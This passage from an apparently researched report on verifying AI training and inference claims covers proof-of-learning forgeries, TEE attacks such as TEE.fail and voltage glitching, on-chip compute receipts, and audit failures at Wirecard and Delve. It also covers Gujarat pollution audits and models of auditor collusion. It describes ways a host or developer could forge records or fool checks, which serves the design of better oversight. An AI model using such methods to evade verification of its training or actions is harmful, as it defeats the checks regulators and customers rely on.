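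In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues produced forgeries with much less computation. They made up intermediate versions of the model and altered the training examples so that rerunning an interval of training gave a result within the permitted error. In 2023, a group that included Jia described further attacks and concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how training works.

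Unlike a proof-of-learning verifier, AFTUNE's customer supplies the data and knows its hash, so the host cannot invent examples to suit a forged record. A regulator checking a developer's own model would not have this protection, because the developer chooses the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an open problem. AFTUNE's results therefore support using it in a dispute between a customer and a host, but are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an audit of a developer.

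### Checking a single answer

AFTUNE can also check which model answered a request. The host saves and hashes the numbers that enter and leave each block of layers, and the customer can later have a TEE repeat part of the computation. For Llama, with four layers to a block, this made answers 4% slower and used 0.84 MB of storage per request, and checking one block took 12.5 seconds. A host answering a million requests a day would have to store 840 GB for each day of records it kept.

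This check needs the host's cooperation, unlike the statistical tests of model identity that customers can run on a reseller, but it can establish what happened to one particular request. It also needs more precise arithmetic than bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. With bfloat16, the rounding errors were so large that a host could in principle change an answer without failing the check. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit numbers, which take twice as much memory.

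Other recent methods require less of the host but also verify less. SVIP requires the host to return some of the model's internal values with each answer, but detects only whether the host answered with a cheaper model. vTune hides a backdoor in the customer's training data and tests for its effect after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues note that vTune catches only a provider that skipped fine-tuning altogether.

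A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model. It would remove the need to trust a TEE, but Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take about three days. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

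### The cost and weaknesses of TEEs

Nvidia's recent AI chips have their own TEEs, so a host could run a whole model inside one instead of rechecking parts of its work later. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100.

| | Without TEE | With TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
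| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

A busy host would lose under 3% of its output, which is a small loss if customers care about proof. But the test covered a small model on one chip, and larger models run on many. Jin and colleagues chose ordinary processors for their checks partly because TEE support on AI chips is inconsistent. Their figure of 31 times the normal training time is for a TEE on an ordinary processor, so it is not directly comparable with Nvidia's.

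TEEs also have a history of security flaws. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite side-channel attacks on two of Intel's designs, SGX and TDX, as a reason not to rely on them. These attacks use indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes, to work out secrets. AFTUNE runs its checks on the same two designs, and Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE from their threat model.

Physical attacks are a particular concern because the host owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys of Intel TEEs with a device attached to the computer's memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. With such a key, a host could sign a false statement about which program it had run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes another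 attack, which briefly disturbs a chip's voltage just as the chip checks its firmware's signature, so that it accepts forged firmware.

Software around the TEE can also fail. In October 2026, an intruder took credentials from the virtual machines of Phala, a company that sells computing in TEEs. An attestation is therefore strong evidence when a host might be careless or want to save a little money, but weaker evidence when the host has a good reason to attack its own hardware.

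### Jobs outside the log

Suppose a host has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a declared training job. Even if every hash matches and every block passes, the other 9,000 could be training an undeclared model without changing the declared job's record. AIBoMGen writes a bill of materials for every job on its platform, but not for jobs the same company runs on other machines. AFTUNE covers only the job the customer ordered.

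Baker and colleagues treat undeclared jobs as a separate problem, which calls for accounting for every known chip and looking for hidden data centres.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose having the chips keep the records. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which would monitor all data and instructions going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the keys that sign the chip's records. The design would be open source so that rival countries could check it for hidden functions.

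The guarantee processor would issue a signed receipt with each result the chip passed on, stating how much computation the result had taken. If three chips contributed 2 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP to a model, another guarantee processor could combine their receipts into one for 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or into a statement that the model took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which would keep the exact figure secret. Receipts could also include hashes of the training data.

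To rule out undeclared jobs, the owner would base compute accounting on receipts from every chip in a facility and verify idle time too. Each chip would sign the receipts for its own work, so the host could not hide a job by adding that job's hours to other customers' entries, as it could in its own records.

If one chip sends its result to two others and a fourth combines their work, simply adding the receipts would count the first chip's work twice, so receipts have to record where each contribution came from. A developer could also disguise the results of outside computation as training data, or train several smaller models separately and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think the problem of disguised data can probably be solved, but they consider combined systems harder to detect and suggest other forms of oversight as well.

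Receipts also cover only known chips that have the device. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. The rest include an estimated 1.12 million in China and many that belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 9,000 chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 days.

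### How far off receipts are

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were planning. That goal now looks unachievable for chips with the device built in. They estimated that adding the device to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the replacement would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

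Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes on-chip counting of computation as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, and adapting them would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against an owner who wants to cheat. Funding has also been modest for work that would change the world's most advanced chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that projects on these guarantees received about $4 million in November 2024.

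Devices that owners can add to existing chips might be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a chip's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. The new card would still need a secure enclosure, because an added part is easier to disconnect than one inside the chip.

Other researchers propose measuring from outside, without modifying the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws to check what its owner says it is doing, with measurements from an Nvidia H200. These methods would reveal less than a receipt would about which model a chip was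 training.

No law requires any of this. Even the Chip Security Act, which would require a much simpler location check, was still a bill in November 2026, according to t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026).

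## Relying on a third party's word: Wirecard and service-provider audit reports

Until chips can sign records of their own work, an outsider who wants to check a host's records usually has to rely on what another company says about them. Financial auditors face the same difficulty, because a company's cash sits in banks that the auditor does not run. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in accounts in Asia that turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for nearly a decade.

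### The missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. It said that partner companies processed payments in Asian countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held the money for settling up with them. According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard first said this money was at OCBC Bank in Singapore, then said it had moved to the Philippines in 2019.

Anyone who read Wirecard's accounts was therefore relying on Wirecard, the trustee and a bank, and only the bank kept the ledger that would show whether the money was there. EY failed for several years to request crucial account information from the Singapore bank, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). A review for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had also missed signs of fraud, departed from professional guidelines and accepted executives'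 verbal assurances on several key questions. EY said it had seen bank statements for the Philippine accounts, but a statement is weak evidence if it reaches the auditor through the audited company or someone working with it, since either could have forged it.

But OCBC itself said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account (one in which a trustee holds money for someone else) at the bank. The Philippine banks told EY that the statements were false. KPMG, another accounting firm, had been investigating Wirecard since 2019 and could not confirm that the money in the Philippines had ever existed. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020.

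Wirecard's administrator has found no trace of the missing €1.7 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). Documents shown at the trial of former chief executive Markus Braun and two other managers included sham contracts and forged account balances, according to the same report. In September 2026, presiding judge Markus Födisch said there was no sign that the partner companies' business had existed either (dpa-AFX, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026).

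All sides at the trial agree that there was a fraud worth billions, but they disagree about who committed it. Braun says that others deceived him and diverted real profits. His co-defendant Oliver Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges, while the third defendant, Wirecard's former chief accountant, denies taking part. The court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

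The court has had difficulty using records from outside Germany, and dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found, refused to testify or did not answer its requests. Braun's chat histories are also missing. They were no longer on his phone when he handed it to prosecutors in the summer of 2020. Neither the missing chats nor any document so far proves beyond doubt that he took part.

### The case against EY and its defence

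In 2023, the German audit regulator, APAS, banned EY from taking on new audits of listed and other "public interest" companies in Germany for two years. It also fined the firm €500,000, which probably cost EY less than the ban. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. APAS explained that the law does not allow a separate penalty for each breach of duty, which helps explain why the firm's fine was so small compared with the €1.9 billion missing from Wirecard's accounts.

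The Irish Times (2023) reported that the regulator, APAS, made no formal decision at the time on whether EY had been negligent or had acted with intent. A year later, people with direct knowledge of the investigation said that APAS considered the audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent, but had not established criminal intent. If EY did not act with intent, its liability in a civil case would be capped at €4 million, about 0.2% of the missing money. APAS's view does not bind the civil courts or the prosecutors, who were still investigating EY partners in April 2024.

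EY has blamed what it called a sophisticated global fraud, RTÉ reports, and says it deeply regrets not finding the fraud sooner. In 2024 it dropped its appeal against the sanctions to end the proceedings, though it said it did not agree with all of the findings. Forged papers can deceive a careful auditor, so EY's defence is somewhat persuasive for the documents it saw, but much less so for its decision not to ask OCBC, the bank in Singapore, directly. OCBC's later denial suggests that a direct request would have exposed the problem. Födisch said in court that the fraud would have come to light more than a year earlier if EY had acted differently.

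Investors who relied on EY's approval of Wirecard's accounts have found it hard to bring claims against EY. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court upheld a decision to keep claims against EY out of a model case, a procedure that settles common questions for many investors at once. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* explains that the procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts with EY's approval attached. Investors can still sue EY individually for failing in its duties as auditor.

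Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by the investors' lawyers, welcomes the ruling because the suspended civil lawsuits in Munich can now resume. It also acknowledges that the court indicated EY would be liable to investors only for intentional harm of a kind the law treats as immoral. The lawyers say they can prove such harm, but APAS, which has investigative powers, did not establish criminal intent.

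### How an external confirmation works

An external confirmation is evidence that an auditor gets directly from a third party. In Wirecard's case, the auditor would have started with the list of accounts in the company's books and chosen which balances to confirm. Auditors take a sample when there are thousands of small balances, but with €1.9 billion recorded in a handful of accounts, there was no reason to leave any out. The company must not choose the balances, because it could steer the auditor towards accounts that exist.

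The auditor then writes to the bank to ask for the balance on a particular date, the name of the account holder and any restrictions on the money. The company usually has to authorise the bank to answer, because banks owe their customers confidentiality. The auditor still sends the letter, since an employee of the company could change the address or swap the contents. For escrow accounts, the letter should go to the bank as well as the trustee, because the trustee may be mistaken or lying about the balance.

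The auditor also needs to check who is answering. An auditor who copies the bank's address from a document the company supplied may be writing to an accomplice. The address should come from an independent source, such as the bank's website or a regulator's register. When the reply arrives, the auditor checks whether it came from that address and whether the signer works in a department that would know the answer. A letterhead and a stamp add little assurance because they are easy to forge. If anything looks odd, the auditor can call the bank's main number to check that the reply is genuine.

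If nobody replies to a confirmation request, the auditor writes again and then looks for other evidence. The auditor can check an unpaid invoice against other records, such as a delivery record or a later payment. For cash, there is hardly any substitute for the bank's own records. If a company cannot get its bank to confirm a billion euros, the auditor has a reason to withhold approval.

An auditor can miss invented customers by ignoring unanswered confirmation letters. Suppose a company lists 1,000 customers who owe it money and has invented 100 of them. A random sample of 100 will contain about 10 invented customers. If 60% of the 90 real customers answer and none of the invented ones do, the auditor gets 54 replies, all of which may match the books. The auditor has learned nothing about the fraud from these replies, because every invented customer is among the 46 who didn't answer. The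 auditor has to follow up all 46 to find the ten with no delivery and no payment.

The current US rule is *AS 2310*, from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It makes the auditor responsible for choosing which items to confirm, sending the requests and receiving the responses. For cash held by a third party, the auditor must either obtain confirmation or directly access information maintained by a knowledgeable outside source, such as the bank's online records, so a screenshot from the company would not count. The standard also bars auditors from relying only on "negative" requests, which ask recipients to reply only if they disagree, because a recipient who doesn't reply may have agreed, ignored the request or never received it.

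The PCAOB adopted the standard in September 2023, partly because auditors and banks now communicate in new ways, including through electronic intermediaries. The PCAOB says the standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. It is too recent to have governed any audit of Wirecard, which was also a German company under German rules.

The CAQ (2023), which represents US audit firms, supported the new standard but wrote only that a confirmation "may" give reliable evidence if the auditor designs and carries it out properly. This caution is reasonable. In experiments since the 1970s, accounting researchers have asked customers to confirm balances that contained planted errors, and many confirmed the wrong figure. Someone in a busy accounts department may sign the form without checking the records, and a customer has little reason to correct a mistake in its own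 favour. A bank's confirmation is more reliable because the bank keeps an exact ledger, and if it confirms money it does not have, someone may try to withdraw it.

### One report for all of a provider's customers

Confirmation works for one balance at a time. A company that uses a cloud provider has broader questions, such as whether the provider keeps intruders out and limits which staff can read customers' files. A provider with 100,000 customers could not let each of them send an auditor, so it hires one audit firm and gives the firm's report to all of them.

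In the US, service-provider audit reports are called SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports, and auditors write them under standards from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts. If an insurer spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, a SOC 1 report could cover how the host measures and bills that use. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether the system does what it is supposed to do.

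That choice matters to someone buying access to a model, because processing integrity covers whether a router sends requests to the model the customer named. A router's operator can get a clean SOC 2 report on security alone, and the auditor may never have checked which model answered.

The provider writes the description of its own system and lists its controls. The auditor tests the controls, records the results and gives an opinion. If the provider leaves a system out of the description, the auditor may give a clean opinion without having examined that system.

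Both kinds of report come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were in place and suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Suppose a host promises to delete prompts after processing them. For a Type 1 report dated June 30, an auditor might check that deletion was enabled on that date. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor would also check samples from different weeks for prompts that should have been deleted. If an engineer switches deletion off on July 2, both reports are still accurate, but a customer who reads either one in November could wrongly believe that the host still deletes prompts.

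The audit report lists the controls that customers must operate themselves, such as requiring two-factor login when the host offers it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, can log every request, but the account holder has to turn logging on. When the host's auditor gives a clean report, the auditor assumes that customers do their part and does not visit them to check.

An audit report can deal with a provider's subcontractors in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the report also describes the subcontractor's controls, and the auditor tests them. The subcontractor has to cooperate and make its own formal statement about them. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor and says what it does, but the auditor doesn't test its controls. The report lists the controls the subcontractor is assumed to have, and the reader has to look elsewhere for evidence of them.

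Carving out a large cloud company is usually sensible, because it has its own SOC reports and would not want thousands of small customers' auditors testing the same data centres. The method becomes risky when the subcontractor has no report of its own, or when nobody reads the two reports together. If the subcontractor refuses to cooperate, the law and the contracts determine whether a customer can inspect it anyway.

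### Three clean reports and a log nobody checked

Suppose a hospital buys an application that drafts letters to patients. The application sends each request to a router, which uses a model on a host's cloud. The application's vendor, the router and the host all have clean Type 2 reports. The router keeps a copy of every prompt to investigate faults, in a storage account it rents from the host. That log contains patients' names and diagnoses.

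| Company | What its auditor tested | What its report leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Application developer | Staff access to the application and its database | Everything at the router, as a carved-out subcontractor |
| Router | Staff logins and software changes on the router's own systems | Storage at the host, as a carved-out subcontractor |
| Host | Physical security, access by the host's staff, separation of customers | Who can open files in each customer's account, as a control for the customer |

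Nobody has examined who at the router can open the log. The host's auditor left that to the router, because the router manages its own account. The router left the log out of its system description and treated storage as the host's responsibility. The application developer's auditor did not examine the router. A former contractor at the router could still have a working password to the patients' data without any of the three audit opinions needing to change.

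A careful reader can find the gap without a site visit by taking each control that one report assumes at another company and looking for a test of it in that company's report. Here, the host's report lists access to stored files as a control that customers must operate. The router is the customer, so its report should include a test of that control, but it doesn't. The hospital would also have to ask the router whether it stores prompts, because the reader has nothing to match if the router's description omits the log.

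The reports also have to cover the same period. If the application developer's report covers January to December, the router's covers April to June, and the host's covers the twelve months to September, the three overlap only from April to June. For the other nine months of the year, at least one company's controls are untested.

If the application developer's report used the inclusive method for the router but carved out the host, it would help only partly, because the developer's auditor would have to recognise that the router, not the host, controls access to the log. If the report included both, the auditor could follow a single letter from the hospital through all three companies and see where copies remained.

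### The allegations against Delve

Even a set of reports read together is worthless if the auditors did not do the tests. In 2026, this was alleged of customers' audits arranged through Delve, a US start-up founded in 2023 whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. Its customers reportedly included AI companies such as Lovable and Bland.

In March, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of writing auditors' conclusions in advance and having audit firms approve them without real checks. The anonymous author claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have collaborated with staff at others. They had analysed draft reports exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those contained the same peculiar sentence about endpoint security. Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion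 before the customer had described its system.

According to deepdelver, the reports also used the same text about the customer's cloud provider whether it was Google, Microsoft or another company, with only the name changed. Readers of such a report cannot tell which controls the customer relies on the cloud provider to operate.

Shared wording about controls is weak evidence of fraud, because many small software companies use the same controls. Shared results are harder to explain. All 259 of the Type 2 reports stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles during the period, and all 259 stated that no customer had left. The periods were about three months long. If each company had a 95% chance of no significant staff changes in three months, and the companies were independent of one another, the chance that all 259 had none would be

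0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or less than two in a million. It is far more likely that the sentence came from a template.

Whether anyone was deceived depends on what happened to the drafts afterwards. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve does not issue reports but gives customers a draft to edit, after which independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version. It adds that the templates come from auditors, that customers may choose their own auditor, and that standard frameworks naturally lead to similar text. By this account, the draft comes before the tests, so any test results in a draft were at best placeholders that the auditors would have had to replace.

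The author says they did not. Final reports that customers, including the payments company Ziina, posted on public web pages allegedly matched the drafts except for a digital signature. If so, that is the strongest evidence in the post, although it covers only companies that published their reports. The auditors' working papers would be more conclusive, because an auditor who tested a control should have a record of which accounts or events they sampled, and when.

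In a video on April 3, Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways". According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also said it was dropping substandard audit firms and offering customers free repeat audits, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short".

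Those steps suggest that some audits were poor, but they are not an admission that Delve faked reports. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It can act against member auditors and refer unlicensed firms to the state authorities.

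IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on the reports may be liable for flawed certificates. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises readers to ask which systems a report covers, what has changed since the tests, who did the audit, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It also suggests being suspicious of "zero incidents" across many companies. A customer with only one report could not have noticed that pattern, but an audit regulator or a large buyer that collects hundreds of reports could find it by comparing them with ordinary text-search software.

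Readers should also check that the certifying body exists. In August 2026, the former chief executive of AiNet, a US data-centre company, agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a US government claim. According to PTI's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Of AiNet Pays USD 1.8 Million To Resolve Case* (2026), the government alleged that he had certified to the Securities and Exchange Commission that experts from "UpTime Council" had inspected the data centre and given it the highest reliability rating. The government said UpTime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site. Writing to the inspectors for their report, at an address the data centre had not supplied, might have revealed this before the contract was signed.

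### From bank balances to prompt logs

The procedure for confirming a bank balance also works for some AI records. An auditor who doubts a reseller's sales figures can choose which months to check, write to the model's developer at an independently verified address and ask how many tokens it billed to the reseller's account. The developer keeps its own count because it wants to be paid. As with a bank, the auditor needs the reseller's permission, and a refusal is informative. An auditor can confirm a host's bill to a developer for rented chips in the same way, by asking the other party.

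A prompt log often has no such second holder. When a customer uses a developer's own API, the developer runs the model, keeps the log and decides when to delete it. If the customer suspects that the developer kept a prompt it had promised to delete, there is no outside party, such as a bank, that can confirm it. The customer's own log can prove what it sent, but not what happened to the text afterwards. Under zero data retention, asking the provider doesn't settle the question, because honest and dishonest providers would both say they kept nothing. A SOC 2 Type 2 report can help if its auditor searched the provider's storage for retained prompts and did not just read the deletion policy.

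Auditors also have less time to check prompt logs than bank balances. An auditor can ask a bank in March about a balance on December 31, because banks keep account records for years. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will have no December prompts left by March. An auditor of prompt logs therefore has to send requests during the period under audit, or arrange in advance for the provider to keep a sample.

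Wirecard claimed something that did not exist. Confirmation is best at detecting this kind of fraud, because the auditor takes an entry in the books and asks someone else whether it is real. A developer that wants to conceal a training job would instead leave it off its list, and the auditor could confirm every listed job without finding the missing one. The auditor therefore has to ask hosts an open question, such as "Which accounts did this company and its subsidiaries hold with you this year, and how many chip-hours did each use?", and also send it to hosts that the developer did not mention.

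How much an auditor can rely on a third party's answer depends on how independent that third party is. Confirmation from a host with a financial interest in an AI developer deserves less weight than confirmation from a bank such as OCBC, which had no stake in whether Wirecard's accounts looked healthy. The auditor may also have a stake if the company it audits chooses and pays it.

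## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: what changes when the audited firm does not choose its auditor

Wirecard chose and paid the auditor that failed to ask its bank about the missing money. Most companies choose and pay their auditors, so it is hard to tell how much harm the arrangement does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured that harm in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Working with the state's pollution regulator, they took the choice of auditor away from about half of 473 industrial plants for two years. Engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy.

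### How plants bought their audits

In 1996, the Gujarat High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and could close a plant that submitted no report.

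Low fees may explain this. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but auditing a textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees, and about nine in ten of the plants that filed reports made textiles. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The three-year limit could do little about this, because a plant that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one.

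### Four changes at once

The researchers randomly divided the eligible small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The old system continued at 240 plants, and the other 233 got a new one for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

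Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the results show how they reported when they expected no check.

### Readings just under the limit

Auditors under the old system reported an unusually large number of plants as just under the legal pollution limit. The table shows the share of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

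| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditor, central pool, repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

At plants under the old system, 59% of the colleges' readings were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Honest readings could also cluster below the limit if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a friendly regulator set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

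Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but the table still shows far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the new system, or simply from firms having more money, which they would have had at every plant they audited.

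### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary) lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11, though other measurements at those plants suggest the extreme readings were genuine.

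The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less in a state whose regulator ignored them.

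Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that these numbers are far from definitive.

### Which change made the difference

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take the higher pay and still skip the measurements if nobody checked. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. Assigning auditors would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the work.

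There is some separate evidence for two of the changes. When accuracy pay began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else at the time could have caused the rise. Audit firms that had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that their readings could be checked there too.

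Research from other markets is broadly consistent with this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. However, a companion study by the Gujarat researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants therefore seem to value an honest audit, but too few to make the old system reliable.

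About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty plants. Better auditors do not help when a plant submits no audit. The test also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if it had run longer.

### A model of the bribed supervisor

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a standard economic model for this kind of problem, with a principal who wants information, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. In Gujarat, these were the regulator, the plant and the auditor. In a scheme that relies on cloud records, they would be the regulator, the AI developer and the host.

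If the principal can see every payment, it can easily get the truth by paying the supervisor a fixed fee whatever the report says, because the supervisor then gains nothing by lying. Hidden payments from the agent give the supervisor a reason to lie. In Tirole's extreme example, the principal learns about the quality of the agent's work only through the supervisor, whose reports become worthless once the agent can secretly pay for them. The principal would then be better off without a supervisor.

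Tirole notes that these hidden payments are usually not money. A plant could promise its auditor next year's contract, for example, and its accounts would show no bribe. Long relationships make such promises easier to enforce, which may explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models how a heavier penalty for a manager can make collusion worse, because the manager is willing to pay the auditor a larger bribe to avoid it. The paper compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best arrangement may be to send the external auditor at random. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges had much the same role as the external auditors, since they were certified to audit a different class of plants and so never competed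 for these clients.

### How large a penalty has to be

A simplified calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when a host would report honestly. Suppose a developer gains *S* by concealing a training job and can pass on a share *k* of that gain to the host as a bribe, with the rest lost in disguising the payment. The regulator pays the host a reward *w* for an honest report. If the host lies, a later check exposes the lie with probability *q*, and the host then pays a penalty *P*.

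An honest host gets *w*. A dishonest one gets at most *kS*, and pays *qP* on average. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable when *w* ≥ *kS* − *qP*, or

*w* + *qP* ≥ *kS*.

Suppose concealment is worth $50 million to the developer, which can pass on 80% of it. There is no reward, and the regulator catches one lie in ten. The penalty must then be at least

*P* = (0.8 × $50 million) / 0.1 = $400 million.

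The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $400 million |
| The regulator catches one lie in five | $200 million |
| The host gets a $10 million reward for honesty | $300 million |
| Concealment is worth $100 million to the developer | $800 million |
| An honest report costs the host $60 million in lost business | $1 billion |

The fourth row shows the effect that Kofman and Lawarree describe. A developer that hides a job avoids the fine, so a higher fine gives it more to gain from hiding the job. If a legislature raises fines for developers but not for hosts, it can therefore make the hosts' records less reliable.

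The regulator could also drop the penalty and pay the host $40 million for an honest report. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme but note that the principal hands over as much as it recovers. They suggest sending two supervisors instead. If the reports disagree, the truthful supervisor shows its evidence and collects a reward, and the liar pays a penalty.

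An agent who has $50 million to protect and must bribe both supervisors can offer them at most $25 million each. A reward and a penalty slightly above $25 million would therefore be enough to deter lying. If one supervisor lies, the other earns more by exposing the lie than by taking the bribe. If one tells the truth, the other would lose more from the penalty for lying than the bribe brings in. The penalty can be far below $400 million because a second supervisor always checks the first.

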